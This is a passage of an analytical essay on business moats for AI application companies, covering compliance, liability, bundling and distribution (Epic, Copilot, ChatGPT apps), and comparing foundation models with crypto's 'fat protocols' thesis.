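Jump, a start-up that sells AI note-taking to financial advisers, has to satisfy its customers' regulators. It records a client meeting, then drafts notes, a follow-up email and updates to the client's record. Mandal and Sinha report that it cuts the paperwork after a meeting from roughly an hour to about five minutes. Many products can summarise a meeting, but Mandal and Sinha argue that compliance lets Jump charge more than a general note-taker, although they give no prices.

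If an adviser suggests that a retired client move $200,000 from bonds into shares, the adviser's firm may have to show that someone supervised the advice, keep a record of what was said and produce that record when an examiner asks years later. These rules come from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the states and FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA also expects firms to document how they supervise their AI systems, according to its 2026 oversight report.

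Jump lets each firm's compliance staff adapt the product to the firm's policies on supervision and record-keeping. They can control who sees a record and how long the firm keeps it, and an audit trail shows what happened to the data. A mistake in the notes can be serious, for example if Jump writes that a client accepted the risk of losing money when the client only asked about it.

A rival would have to match these controls, connect to the databases where advisers keep client records and pass each firm's own checks. It wouldn't need a licence to give financial advice, because the adviser gives the advice and the firm must supervise it. A well-funded company could probably build the features in a year or two. Persuading a large firm to repeat its checks on a new supplier might take longer. So compliance protects Jump much as integration does, by making existing customers reluctant to switch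 suppliers.

Jump reached about 27,000 advisers in under two years, or roughly one in ten in the United States, according to the company and the trade press. Its customers include large firms such as LPL Financial and Osaic. These figures suggest that advisers like the product, but they are weak evidence that compliance requirements keep competitors out. If one start-up could satisfy so many compliance departments in two years, another might do the same, and most advisers have yet to choose Jump. The growth could also be explained by the hour Jump saves advisers after each meeting. Jump could test whether compliance matters by comparing how often it beats general note-takers at strictly supervised brokerages and at firms with fewer rules.

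### Requirements that every seller meets

Large customers often ask a software supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor assesses the supplier's security controls. A supplier without one may lose the sale before anyone looks at its product. But the report gives a supplier little advantage when all of its serious competitors have one too.

Whether a requirement keeps sellers out depends on its cost compared with the size of the market. Suppose the sellers of a specialised product equally share earnings of $10 million a year before compliance costs. A hundred sellers can break even if compliance costs each of them $100,000 a year, but only three can if it costs $3 million. The higher cost protects whichever three are in the market, but a model developer could easily pay it if it wanted to be one of them.

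OpenAI and Anthropic already meet the usual security and privacy requirements. Both have SOC 2 reports for their business products and offer single sign-on, audit logs, and controls over how long they keep data. Eligible customers can also sign the agreement that American health-privacy law requires before a supplier handles patients' records. An application company that advertises only these things has no advantage over the company that supplies its model.

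Mandal and Sinha expect general suppliers to avoid the more specialised work, such as setting up supervision for each brokerage firm. That seems plausible for small markets, but a supplier could sell the assistant and let a company that already archives brokers' emails handle the records.

Some approvals cover a particular product for a particular use, and these are harder to bypass. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to authorise certain medical software before a company can sell it. In 2018 it authorised a program from the start-up Viz.ai that checks brain scans for signs of a stroke and alerts a specialist. That authorisation doesn't cover a newer general model, even one that reads scans better.

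Viz.ai used the FDA's De Novo route, which is for new types of device. In the 2025 financial year the standard application fee was $162,235, and the FDA aimed to decide within 150 days, not counting time spent waiting for the applicant. A later company with a similar product can usually take the cheaper 510(k) route by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The 510(k) fee was $24,335 and the target was 90 days. Gathering the clinical evidence can cost far more than either fee. The first company is therefore protected for a while, but its authorisation makes it easier for others to follow.

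Approval can also slow down the company that has it. Viz.ai might need another FDA review to switch to a better model if the change could significantly affect safety or accuracy, unless the agency had already approved a plan for such changes. A company in an unregulated market could release the same upgrade immediately.

Other companies get permission to do the regulated work themselves. Mandal and Sinha list several new law firms built around AI, including Crosby and Garfield. In 2025, the regulator of solicitors in England and Wales authorised Garfield to help businesses recover small unpaid debts. Human solicitors are accountable for the results. OpenAI could apply to set up a law firm too, but it would then be responsible for legal work.

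### Paying for mistakes

Model developers usually leave customers responsible for mistakes, as Anthropic did when it told users of its legal plugin to have lawyers check the results. An application company that agreed to pay for its product's mistakes would offer something that a better model doesn't provide.

Suppose a contract reviewer handles 10,000 agreements a year, and in one out of every 1,000 it misses a clause that costs the customer $50,000. If the company selling it covers those losses, it should expect to pay for ten a year, which comes to $500,000, or $50 per review. A rival whose product makes twice as many costly mistakes would have to budget $100 per review for the same promise. Buyers find it hard to measure accuracy, but they can easily compare two prices for a guaranteed review.

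To make such a promise safely, a company needs a good estimate of how often its product fails. Years of past reviews would help, and a new competitor wouldn't have them. But a model upgrade can make some of that history useless, because the new model makes different mistakes. The new model can also make the same mistake for every customer at once. If an upgrade raised the rate of costly errors to one in 100 for a month, the company could expect about eight losses that month, costing more than $400,000 in total, instead of fewer than one.

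The company must also be able to pay. A start-up with $5 million in the bank can't credibly promise to cover a $100 million loss, so it would have to limit its promise or find an insurer. OpenAI and Anthropic have much more money, but they would be reckless to give the same guarantee to every user in every profession, whereas a specialist can restrict its promise to one kind of error in one kind of contract. So accepting liability probably protects a company against a model developer better than a security certificate does.

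An application company's guarantee against errors is a weaker defence against insurers, large law firms and established software companies, which have the money to pay claims and may have long experience of handling them. The advantage also depends on the courts accepting model developers' disclaimers. If judges held developers responsible for errors despite those disclaimers, developers would have to budget for the losses too, and the guarantee would no longer set the application company apart.

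## Distribution through existing customers, defaults and bundles

An established software company can take customers from a start-up without a better product or any special data, because it already sells them something else. Suppose the company that makes a legal team's word processor adds a contract-review button that catches as many bad clauses as a start-up's product. The team's employer approved this supplier years ago, so nobody has to negotiate a contract or repeat the security checks. Lawyers see the button whenever they open an agreement, while the start-up's product needs another login. A manager who chooses a familiar brand is also less likely to get the blame if the product makes a mistake.

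The established company can also reach more buyers. Microsoft has about 500,000 partner companies worldwide, according to *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026), and many of them sell or install its products. A start-up with ten salespeople who each win two customers a month would need more than four years to reach 1,000 customers.

### Why a $20 product must be worth $20 more

Suppose an office suite includes an AI assistant worth $50 a month to a particular user, and a start-up sells a better one, worth $65, for $20. If the suite's owner also charged $20 for its assistant, the user would gain $30 from that one and $45 from the start-up's, and would choose the start-up's. But if the suite's assistant costs nothing extra, the user gains $50 from it and chooses it, even though the start-up's is better. To win the user, the start-up's assistant would have to be worth over $20 more than the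 suite's or cost less than $15.

The cost of approving a new supplier makes this harder. Checks that cost an employer $6,000 add $5 per user each month if 50 people use the product for two years. The start-up's product must then be worth $25 more than the bundled one.

Bundling is weaker against a product that a few people value highly. Suppose an employer has 1,000 staff and the start-up charges $20 a month per seat. The start-up's product is worth $40 a month more than the bundled one to each of 100 specialists, and $5 more to each of the other 900 staff. Buying it for everyone would cost $20,000 a month and add only $8,500 of value, while buying it for the specialists would cost $2,000 and add $4,000. The start-up would lose the other 900 seats, but it could charge nearly twice as much for the 100 it keeps.

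Somebody has to pay for the bundled assistant's inference. If an assistant cost $5 a month to run for each of 450 million users, the bill would be $27 billion a year. The suite's owner could limit usage, charge separately for the assistant, or raise the price of the whole suite. A higher suite price is the worst of these for a start-up, because customers pay it whether or not they use the assistant, so the assistant still looks free when somebody proposes buying an alternative.

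### Control of complementary assets

*Old Moats for New Models*, a 2024 paper by the economists Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, applies Teece's theory of complementary assets to generative AI. It predicts that technical knowledge will spread, making control of other assets more important. In one of its examples, synthetic insulin, patents on the formulation expired more than two decades ago, but Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the market because of their brands and distribution.

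Knowledge of how to build language models spread quickly after March 2023, when Meta's Llama model was leaked online about a week after Meta started accepting requests for access. By the end of the year, 30% of new language models from start-ups and academic groups descended from Llama. Customers nevertheless kept adopting closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This suggests that a free and fairly good model wasn't enough to win them, but it doesn't prove that complementary assets kept them, because the closed models were often better.

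Azoulay and colleagues listed six assets that a model developer needs: computing power, the capacity to run a model for many users, safety procedures, benchmarks, private training data and user feedback. They predicted that a few firms would control these assets and confine newcomers to building applications, much as Apple and Google had done with smartphones. They also pointed out that the owners of Chrome, Edge and WhatsApp could make their preferred model the default, then use people's location or browsing history to improve its answers.

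The prediction of concentration looks correct so far. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic earned 89% of the revenue among 35 leading AI start-ups, according to an analysis by The Information that Rike and Buchanan cite. This figure excludes Google and Microsoft. It may also count some money twice, once when a programmer pays Cursor and again when Cursor pays Anthropic.

Azoulay and colleagues were less successful at predicting which companies would lead. They thought the leaders would probably be existing giants, although they allowed that newcomers might take over. OpenAI and Anthropic began as start-ups, but they depend on older companies for computing and for some of their customers.

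In the paper, the main hope for an open market was a "rogue" technology giant, probably Meta, that would give away good models for its own reasons. Much of the pressure toward an open market has come from China instead. Rike and Buchanan report that Chinese companies offer models that rival OpenAI's and Anthropic's at 10–20% of the price, and Cursor built its Composer models on one of them.

The prediction that newcomers would end up in the application layer matters most to application companies. Most newcomers did end up there, but OpenAI and Anthropic later entered it too, so it hasn't been as safe for newcomers as the smartphone comparison implied.

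A start-up can't quickly match some of an incumbent's assets. Rike and Buchanan credit companies such as Salesforce and Workday with stored data, customers' trust, large customer bases and strong balance sheets, which took many years to build. A start-up can't become a hospital's system of record in the time it takes the existing vendor to add a note-taking feature. But before the incumbent releases a competing feature, the start-up can sign contracts, get users accustomed to its product and develop other products to sell them. Abridge, which makes software for doctors, had about two years to do this.

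### Epic and the medical scribes

Abridge sells a medical scribe, software that listens to an appointment and drafts the doctor's note. Many of its users work in Epic, their hospitals' patient record system. In August 2023 Abridge announced it had become Epic's first "Pal", a partner whose product Epic would help bring to its own customers. Sacra's *Abridge* estimates that the company had $100 million in annual recurring revenue by May 2025, up from $60 million at the end of 2024.

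On 19 August 2025 Epic said it would release its own scribe, according to Digital Health's *Epic announces the launch of native AI charting tool*. Epic built it with Microsoft, which already sold a scribe. KLAS, a healthcare research firm, then interviewed 35 Epic customers who had attended the conference where Epic announced the product. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s ambient speech push could reshape market* reports that 19 of them (54%) were likely to adopt Epic's scribe within two years. All five that had no scribe expected to adopt it quickly.

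These customers hadn't used the product yet. They were interested because they were loyal to Epic, the product would link to patients' records and it might be cheaper. One chief operating officer complained that Epic had told customers to choose a partner and then built the same thing itself. Another customer quoted by HIT Consultant (2025) felt sorry for its current supplier but would probably replace it "when Epic's solution is ready for prime time".

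KLAS's results are good evidence of how much distribution can help a product before anyone has tried it, but weaker evidence of what hospitals will buy. People who travel to a supplier's conference are probably more loyal than its average customer, and telling an interviewer about a plan doesn't commit a hospital to it. Customers of Abridge and other independent scribes were also more cautious than Microsoft's customers. They wanted to see whether Epic's product would work for medical specialties, and many expected to keep a separate scribe for some specialties. The example of the 100 specialists shows the same pattern.

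Epic released its scribe, AI Charting, in February 2026. It drafts the note and prepares orders, such as tests, based on the conversation. Seven organisations were using it at launch, according to TechTarget's *Epic's AI Charting goes live*. By July, Epic's scribe had also reached hospital nurses, as Pennic (2026) reported in *Mount Sinai Medical Center Extends Epic’s Ambient AI to Inpatient Nursing*.

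A feature inside the record system can spread quickly. Epic says clinicians were using another of its AI features, which summarises a patient's chart before a visit, more than 16 million times a month by February, nearly three times as often as in November. They didn't have to choose a supplier or open another program to use it.

Epic also has a price advantage, but doctors' time is expensive enough that a better scribe could overcome it. Sacra puts Abridge's price at about $2,500 per clinician a year. If Epic charged $1,200, Abridge would have to be worth $1,300 more per clinician each year. If a clinician's hour is worth $100, Abridge would need to save 13 more hours a year than Epic's scribe, or 15 minutes a week. A scribe that needed fewer corrections could plausibly do that. The hospital would also have to benefit from the time saved, such as through more appointments or fewer resignations.

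Abridge doesn't appear to have collapsed since Epic's entry. It had more than 150 partner health systems when investors valued it at $5.3 billion in 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *With a $5.3B valuation, Abridge sends a message*. Abridge (2026) said in August that more than 300 health systems had adopted its clinical decision support, a tool that advises doctors, since April. Both figures come from the company and count different things, so they can't be used to calculate growth. Some hospitals may also still be under contracts they signed before Epic's scribe existed. Renewals at hospitals that have tried both products would be a much better test of whether Abridge can keep its customers.

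Pennic's *Abridge Unveils AI-Native Clinician Intelligence Platform with Enterprise-Wide Northwestern Medicine Rollout* (2026) describes how Abridge has also expanded beyond note-taking into insurance claims, nursing and custom models. Since August, a hospital that uses Abridge can give the advice tool to every clinician, regardless of how they write their notes, so a doctor could use Epic's scribe and still be an Abridge user. This is a sensible response to a cheap rival, but the tool needs the patient's chart, and in many hospitals the chart is in Epic.

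Customers that don't use Epic are safer. In September 2026 Abridge won a place on a Department of Veterans Affairs contract that covers the department's own record systems and is worth up to $775.7 million, according to Pennic's *Abridge Wins Seat on $775.7M VA Enterprise Contract* (2026). Abridge may receive only a small part of that sum. Companies other than Epic can also offer doctors a scribe cheaply. Doximity, an online network for doctors, launched a free one in 2025, according to Rock Health's *Disrupting the disruptor*.

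Hospitals don't always switch on the features their main supplier gives them. Memorial Health, in Savannah, Georgia, held off on 50 of Epic's AI features in September 2026 and planned to introduce them gradually with clinical oversight (Diaz, 2026, *Memorial Health holds off on 50 Epic AI features*). Even if a feature costs nothing extra, someone has to check that it is safe and train people to use it. When a supplier releases 50 features at once, its customers may be limited more by staff time than by budget.

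A survey of outpatient practices found a similar gap between what buyers want and what they use. Pennic's *KLAS* (2026) reports that practices increasingly preferred a single suite, but 57% still relied on another company for a scribe. The article appeared within days of the release of Epic's AI Charting, too early to show the product's effect on the market.

### Microsoft Copilot

Microsoft has an even larger set of customers to sell to. Microsoft 365, its suite of office software, had about 450 million paid business seats in early 2026. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that works across Word, Excel, Outlook and the rest of the suite, costs an extra $30 per user each month at the list price. Foley (2026) and two later reports from her employer, the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026), give the number of seats with a paid Copilot subscription:

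| Results published in 2026 | Paid Copilot seats | Share of 450 million |
|---|---|---|
| January | 15 million | 3.3% |
| April | 20 million | 4.4% |
| July | 30 million | 6.7% |

Despite Microsoft's brand, sales force and place on the user's screen, more than 90% of seats had no paid Copilot subscription in July. Many more people used Copilot Chat, a more basic version included in their existing subscription. Good distribution persuaded people to try an assistant but was much less effective at getting their employers to pay $30 for one, and Directions on Microsoft reports that many customers got discounts of 20–40%.

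Even a small share of Microsoft's customers is a huge business. If all 30 million paid seats were sold at a 20–40% discount, Copilot would bring in $6.5–8.6 billion a year, at least 16 times the recurring revenue Harvey reported in September 2026. The number of paid seats also doubled in six months, although the figures don't show how much of that growth came from a better product and how much from discounts and a determined sales force.

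Microsoft published no new seat total in October. *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026) puts the Microsoft 365 base at 470 million by that month. Millward reports that Copilot's daily users had grown by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year. Growth in daily users is better evidence of usefulness than seat numbers, since an employer can buy a seat that nobody uses.

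It is harder to tell whether people prefer Copilot. Microsoft said that user satisfaction with Copilot had improved by nearly 20% in a quarter to a record high, but that doesn't tell us how it compares with ChatGPT or Claude. Microsoft was also trying to reduce its employees' use of Claude, so some of them presumably preferred it to Copilot for at least part of their work, perhaps coding.

Microsoft now also sells Copilot as part of its E7 licence, a larger bundle that includes security products, tools for managing AI agents and everything in the cheaper E5 licence. E7 had millions of paid seats by October. An employer might buy E7 for the security products, so an E7 seat is weaker evidence of demand for Copilot than a separate $30 subscription. E7 customers are also harder for a start-up selling an AI assistant to win, because their staff already have Copilot.

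Bundling doesn't remove the cost of inference, and Microsoft has started to charge for some of it separately. It scheduled usage-based billing to begin on 1 December 2026 for small businesses with Copilot licences. The billing is on by default, with a monthly spending limit of 4,000 credits per user, which customers can set to zero. These charges could make a start-up's fixed price look better to buyers who notice them.

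Copilot's default settings also affect model developers. In October, 90% of Copilot queries used a mode in which Microsoft's software chooses the model for each task. If Microsoft can replace one developer's model with another's without many users noticing, a developer that sells through Copilot has the same problem as a start-up that sells through Epic.

### Applications inside ChatGPT

OpenAI has more than 800 million weekly users, according to *ChatGPT App Directory Explained* (Abbadia, 2026). An application company that can't afford a sales force might find customers among them, much as small developers once did in phone app stores.

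OpenAI's first attempt at this, the GPT Store, offered customised versions of ChatGPT. Abbadia describes them as limited to prompt-based changes, so most were thin wrappers inside OpenAI's product. Developers of popular ones gained an audience, but the users were still OpenAI's customers.

The newer applications connect ChatGPT to outside companies' software, so they can use live data and take actions. OpenAI opened submissions in December 2025 and added a directory of applications, each of which it checks before listing. According to OpenAI's *Introducing apps in ChatGPT*, applications that meet higher standards of design and function may be featured more prominently in the directory and in conversations. *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* adds that ChatGPT may in future recommend popular applications.

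A recommendation during a conversation could be worth much more than a place in a directory. Someone who asks ChatGPT to plan a kitchen may accept the first shop it suggests without looking at any others. OpenAI controls how ChatGPT ranks these suggestions, and an application could lose most of its new users overnight if the ranking changed.

The size of ChatGPT's audience is a poor guide to what an application will earn. Suppose one in 1,000 of the 800 million weekly users opens an application, and 1% of those people subscribe for $20 a month. The application gets 800,000 visitors but only 8,000 subscribers, who pay $160,000 a month. That would be excellent revenue for a team of five, though OpenAI would barely notice it. OpenAI's announcements don't include revenue figures for the GPT Store or the newer applications.

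Developers initially kept control of some payments. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Developers Can Submit Apps to ChatGPT* (2025) reported that a shop could send people from ChatGPT to its own website to buy physical goods. The shop then learns who bought what and can contact the customer again. OpenAI was still considering how to handle digital goods, which include most of what an AI application company sells. In mid-2026, OpenAI's *Build with the Apps SDK* still promised details later, along with support for checkout inside ChatGPT. Checkout there would be more convenient for buyers but would give them less reason to visit the seller's site.

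In 2024, Azoulay and colleagues worried about this kind of power, asking how much model developers should be able to charge outside applications and whether they should be allowed to use the data those applications rely on. OpenAI hadn't settled its terms by mid-2026, so it is too early to say whether its directory will become as restrictive as the phone app stores. But OpenAI has a reason to look for new income. EMARKETER cites a projection that the company will spend $143 billion more than it takes in through 2029, and notes that the directory doesn't by itself give OpenAI a way to make money.

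An application company can reduce the risk by appearing in several assistants. Abbadia says that ChatGPT's applications use Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, so a developer can reuse much of the work for Claude. Azoulay and colleagues recommended that policymakers encourage such common standards. But a standard for connecting applications to assistants doesn't determine how an assistant ranks them. When a lawyer asks ChatGPT to review a contract, Harvey's plugin and OpenAI's Astra for Law could both do the job, and OpenAI decides which one the lawyer sees first.

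## The comparison with "fat protocols" in crypto

Crypto investors have argued for ten years about whether most of the value will go to the shared technology or to the applications built on it. OpenAI has a very similar relationship with the applications that run on its models.

A blockchain is a public record of transactions. Many computers keep copies of it, and no single company needs to control it. Its protocol is the set of rules those computers follow. Most blockchains have a token, a digital coin that people can trade and usually have to spend to use the network. On Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, users pay a fee in its token, ether, to record a transaction. Anyone can build an application on Ethereum, such as an exchange where people swap one token for another.

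### Monegro's argument

In the 2016 essay *Fat Protocols*, Joel Monegro, an investor at the venture capital firm USV, predicted that blockchain protocols would end up with most of the value. On the web, protocols such as HTTP, for web pages, and SMTP, for email, were very useful, but investing in them rarely paid. Google and Facebook made the money, largely from data they kept to themselves. Monegro described the web as having "thin" protocols and "fat" applications, and expected blockchains to reverse this.

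Applications would be thin because they share their data. A new search engine starts without Google's record of what people search for, but every application on a blockchain can read the same transactions. Monegro pointed out that people could easily switch between dozens of crypto exchanges, so the exchanges had to keep cutting costs and improving.

The protocol would be fat because of its token. Suppose a file-storage network has 10,000 tokens and each user has to hold $100 worth. If 1,000 users hold all the tokens, each token is worth $10. If a popular new application then brings the total to 5,000 users, each token is worth $50. A programmer who owned 1,000 tokens has gained $40,000, even if their own application makes no money. Gains like this attract more programmers, whose applications bring more users, and the price rises again.

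Monegro concluded that "the market cap of the protocol always grows faster than the combined value" of its applications, where market cap is a token's price times the number of tokens. At the time, Bitcoin was worth about $10 billion, and no company built on it was worth more than a few hundred million dollars.

The loop works only if people hold their tokens. If users buy a token seconds before they pay, and whoever receives it sells it immediately, one token can serve hundreds of users a day and its price need not rise with use. Monegro knew that speculation drove much of the early growth and thought this was mostly good, because it funded new technology. But speculation also allows a high price to reflect buyers' hopes for a token as much as its actual use.

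### How the prediction turned out

By market value, Monegro was right for a long time. 1kx's *2025 Onchain Revenue Report* (2025) covers more than 1,200 protocols, including applications. In the third quarter of 2025, blockchains other than Bitcoin made up 91% of the market value it analysed but collected only 12% of user fees, down from 56% in 2021. Financial applications, such as exchanges and lending services, collected 73% of the fees and made up 6% of the market value.

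1kx invests in crypto and has been too optimistic about it. It forecast $32 billion in fees for 2026, but its *Onchain revenue dashboard* (2026) shows that fees at October's pace would total less than $18 billion a year.

Blockchains collected less mainly because they became cheaper to use. The average cost of a transaction fell from 63 cents in the second half of 2021 to 9 cents in the first half of 2025. Between those two periods, Ethereum's total fees fell about 95%, from $6.3 billion to $0.3 billion, although ether's price and the number of transactions were similar. Its revenue fell by another 69% in the first half of 2026, according to 21shares' *Ethereum's H1 2026 earnings* (2026).

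Teemu Paivinen had predicted something like this in a reply to Monegro. Paivinen agreed that protocols as a group would capture most of the value, but expected each one to be thin. Anyone can "fork" a protocol by copying its code and starting a competing version, and a protocol that takes a lot of money from its users gives others a reason to do so.

Fees fit this prediction fairly well. Ethereum's share of all blockchain fees fell from 86% in late 2021 to about 15% in early 2025, though competitors with their own code caused more of that drop than forks did. Market values fit it badly. Bitcoin Cash kept Bitcoin's code and transaction history when it split off in 2017, but evidently not people's confidence in the coin. Nearly the same number of each coin exists today, yet in early December 2026 one bitcoin cost $59,432 and one Bitcoin Cash coin cost $215, according to prices published with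 *Anthropic and SpaceX are worth more than 1,000 top cryptos* (Tomlin, 2026).

The research firm Delphi Digital argues for a "fat application" thesis, which holds that successful applications will try to keep more of what their users pay because they are businesses. They can launch their own blockchains, as the exchange Uniswap did with Unichain, or control the order of transactions. Suppose a large purchase is about to push a token's price from $100 to $102. Someone who sees it coming can buy at $100 and then sell at $102. Whoever sets the order of transactions can sell that opportunity, or prevent such trades and attract more traders, but an application can do neither if it leaves the ordering to Ethereum.

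Even if applications take most of the money, individual companies may not be safe. Tomo (2024), in *From Fat Protocols to Fat Apps*, expects applications to gain as a group without any of them dominating, because they can't lock up their users' data. Evidence from 1kx supports this, with up to 25% of the top 20 fee earners changing every quarter and Uniswap's share of decentralized exchange fees falling from 44% to 16% in a year.

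Some of the money has since moved to companies that control access to customers. FintecDaily's *Hyperliquid 年入 10 亿美元、Stripe 巨额收购，加密正走向收入优先？* (2026) reports that Circle, which issues a token worth one dollar, gives 60% of the interest on its reserves to the companies that distribute the token. Two-thirds of Uniswap's fees now come through a single channel, Robinhood Chain. An application that avoids an expensive protocol can still depend on another company for its customers.

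### Why fees and market values give opposite answers

Suppose a blockchain collects $50 million a year in fees and its tokens are worth $50 billion. An exchange built on it collects $100 million a year, and its tokens are worth $1 billion. The exchange collects two-thirds of the combined fees but has only about 2% of the combined market value. The blockchain is valued at 1,000 times its annual fees and the exchange at 10 times. The real gap was even wider in the third quarter of 2025, when 1kx found a median ratio of 3,902 for blockchains and 17 for financial applications. A median gives a tiny blockchain as much weight as Ethereum, but Delphi Digital also found a large gap between well-known tokens. Ether traded at over 300 times revenue, while the token of Maker, a lending application, traded at 6 times earnings.

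People may hold a blockchain's token as savings or as security for a loan, and neither use depends much on fees. The title of one essay, *Applications Capture Fees, Blockchains Store Value*, summarizes this view. If it is correct, a token's price is partly the price of a currency, and comparing that price with fees is a bit like valuing the dollar by what banks charge for transfers.

The comparison of market values also leaves out applications that have no token, though these collected 24% of all fees in the first half of 2025.

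Fees, on the other hand, overstate what applications keep. An exchange might charge traders $100 and pass $85 to the people who supplied the tokens for trading. 1kx counts the $100 as fees and only the other $15 as revenue. Revenue can also overstate profit. Fraussen's *The Pressure of Inflation on Layer 1 Valuations* points out that most blockchains with hundreds of millions of dollars in fees still lose money for their token holders. These blockchains pay the people who run the network partly in new tokens, which makes existing ones worth less. If a blockchain passes $100 million in fees to its holders but issues $1 billion in new tokens to others, the holders are about $900 million worse off.

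The answer can also depend on what counts as a blockchain. Hyperliquid runs both a blockchain and an exchange on it. *Hyperliquid's $748 Million Revenue Beats Ethereum, Solana and BNB Chain Combined* (Rivas, 2026) reports BlackRock's estimate of its revenue for the year to September 2026, which averages about $62 million a month. But a November snapshot of blockchains' revenue, published by EconoTimes (2026), puts Hyperliquid's chain revenue at only $1.07 million for 30 days in the autumn. The periods differ, but the main reason for the gap is presumably that BlackRock includes trading fees and the snapshot doesn't. Hyperliquid therefore looks like a fat protocol in BlackRock's figures and a fat application in the snapshot.

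Applications still earn more than blockchains, according to recent revenue figures. Applications on the Solana blockchain earned $143 million in August 2026, or 38% of the world total, according to Solana Compass' *Solana tops all blockchains for app revenue in August 2026* (2026). That implies about $377 million for all applications. The blockchains in EconoTimes' snapshot together earned $35 million. The figures cover different months, but that probably doesn't explain a tenfold gap.

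### How AI models differ from blockchains

Monegro's argument carries over to AI only in part:

| | Blockchain | Foundation model |
|---|---|---|
| Shared base | Many applications run on one network | Many applications buy from a few developers |
| Data | Every application can read the same transactions | Customers decide who can read their files |
| Token | Users need it to pay fees | Customers pay in ordinary money |
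| Copying | Anyone can copy the code, but not the users | Anyone can download an open-weight model, but not a closed one |
| Cost of use | A fee for limited space on the network | Chips and electricity for every request |
| Ownership | Anyone who holds the token | The developer's shareholders |
| Switching | Users may have to move their assets | The application changes a setting and repeats its tests |

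The comparison works best when many similar applications depend on the same supplier. Suppose ten companies sell contract reviews for $100 a month and each pays Anthropic $30 per customer. If competition cuts the price to $40, each company keeps $10 per customer instead of $70. Anthropic still gets $30 per customer, whichever company the customer chooses. This is close to what Monegro expected, which was that the supplier would profit from competition among the companies it supplies.

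It works much less well if OpenAI sells an equally good model for $10. The contract reviewers can then switch, and most of their customers won't notice. An exchange on Ethereum can't switch blockchains so easily, because its users keep their tokens on Ethereum.

AI applications also have a better chance than crypto applications of keeping useful data to themselves. A new crypto exchange can read the same transactions as its competitors, while a company launching a contract-review product has no access to a competitor's log of corrections. The Model Context Protocol makes customers' files easier to share, but only with products those customers approve.

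AI has no equivalent of the token loop. Anthropic is now publicly traded, so the founder of an application company could buy its shares and gain if Claude did well. But lawyers don't need shares to use Claude. More use raises the share price only if investors expect it to bring more profit, and each request costs Anthropic money.

A company that owns a model can also decide to compete with its customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Code. Bitcoin has no owner who could do this. Hyperliquid is a closer match for Anthropic because it runs its own exchange. According to Rivas, nearly 77% of Hyperliquid's gross revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from that exchange's perpetual futures, which are contracts with no expiry date that let traders bet on a price. Hyperliquid still has a reason to welcome outside developers, who build trading screens and markets on its system and receive 16% of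 all fees, as FintecDaily reports. An application can also build the layer it runs on, as Uniswap did when it launched its own blockchain and Cursor did when it trained its own models.

### Are models more like HTTP?

Many investors think the web is a better comparison than crypto. *Models Aren't Moats* calls it conventional wisdom that models will become commodities and applications will capture the value. It quotes Andrew Chen of a16z, who predicted in September 2025 that the next few years would belong to people who build "business logic" on top of other companies' models. Chen's firm invests in AI companies, so it would benefit if he were right.

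In *The moat is moot*, Nicolas (2026) also compares models to email, HTTP and text messaging, which are open protocols that very profitable industries are built on. But Nicolas expects the leading model developers to stay profitable, partly because of figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers buy access to many models. In October 2026, open-weight models supplied about 70% of the paid tokens there, but closed models received 72% of the money. A million tokens cost 52 cents on average from closed models and 8.4 cents from open ones, which made closed models 6.2 times as expensive, up from 4.3 times in January.

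Nicolas's explanation is that open models take about four months to catch up, while Anthropic and OpenAI typically release a new model every eight weeks. By the time open models match one release, customers have a newer one to pay extra for.

The price comparison doesn't account for differences between tasks. Programmers may have moved their easy tasks to open models and kept the most expensive closed ones for hard tasks, which would widen the gap even if no individual price changed. OpenRouter's customers are also probably more willing than most to switch models. But they still spend most of their money on the expensive ones, which would be hard to explain if models were as interchangeable as email servers.

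HTTP also has no owner who can charge people for using it, whereas Anthropic charges for its models. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic had $4.8 billion in direct costs on $33.2 billion of revenue, a gross margin of about 85%. One analyst cited by Nicolas puts the margin at about 65% by also counting payments to cloud partners and the computing used by free users as costs. An open-weight model is more like HTTP because anyone can use it without paying its developer, but someone still has to pay for the chips it runs on.

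### Who earns what in AI

1kx can add up crypto fees because blockchains are public. Payments for AI are mostly private, so estimates depend on company filings, announcements and leaks. These are some of the better figures for single companies:

| Company | Period | Revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | about $4.6 billion | not given |
| Anthropic | January–September 2026 | $33.2 billion | 65–85% |
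| Cursor | year to January 2026 | about $0.77 billion | −23% in the last quarter |
| Harvey | September 2026 | over $0.4 billion, annual recurring | not given |

Market values are even more lopsided. Tomlin puts Anthropic at $1.48 trillion in early December 2026, about 95 times Harvey's valuation in September. SpaceX was worth $1.87 trillion, though that includes its rocket and satellite businesses. The gap between Anthropic and Harvey looks a lot like the one Monegro saw between Bitcoin and the companies built on it.

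A smaller company can still be the better investment. Monegro made this point about crypto in *Thin Applications*, a 2020 follow-up published by Placeholder, where he warned against confusing the value a protocol captures with the return its investors get. To double its investors' money, Anthropic would have to add $1.48 trillion in value, while Harvey would have to add $15.5 billion.

Adding up revenue by layer counts some of the money more than once. Suppose a law firm pays Harvey $100, Harvey pays Anthropic $30 of that for its model, and Anthropic pays Amazon $10 for computing. The three companies report a total of $140 in revenue, but the customer spent only $100. A split that counts each dollar once would give $70 to the application, $20 to the model and $10 to computing.

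A bigger problem is that model developers also sell applications. OpenAI and Anthropic's 89% share of leading start-ups' revenue, for example, includes sales of ChatGPT and Claude Code. The figure is good evidence that those two companies are winning, but it does little to show that models earn more than applications.

Calculating separate profits for Anthropic's model and application businesses requires a price for the tokens that one supplies to the other. The $20 coding subscription described earlier used $30 of tokens at list price, which cost Anthropic about $4.40 to supply. If Claude Code paid list price, it would lose $10 on the subscriber and the model business would make $25.60. If Claude Code paid only the cost of running the model, it would make $15.60 and the model business would make nothing. Anthropic makes $15.60 in both cases, so the split between model and application depends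 on an accounting choice.

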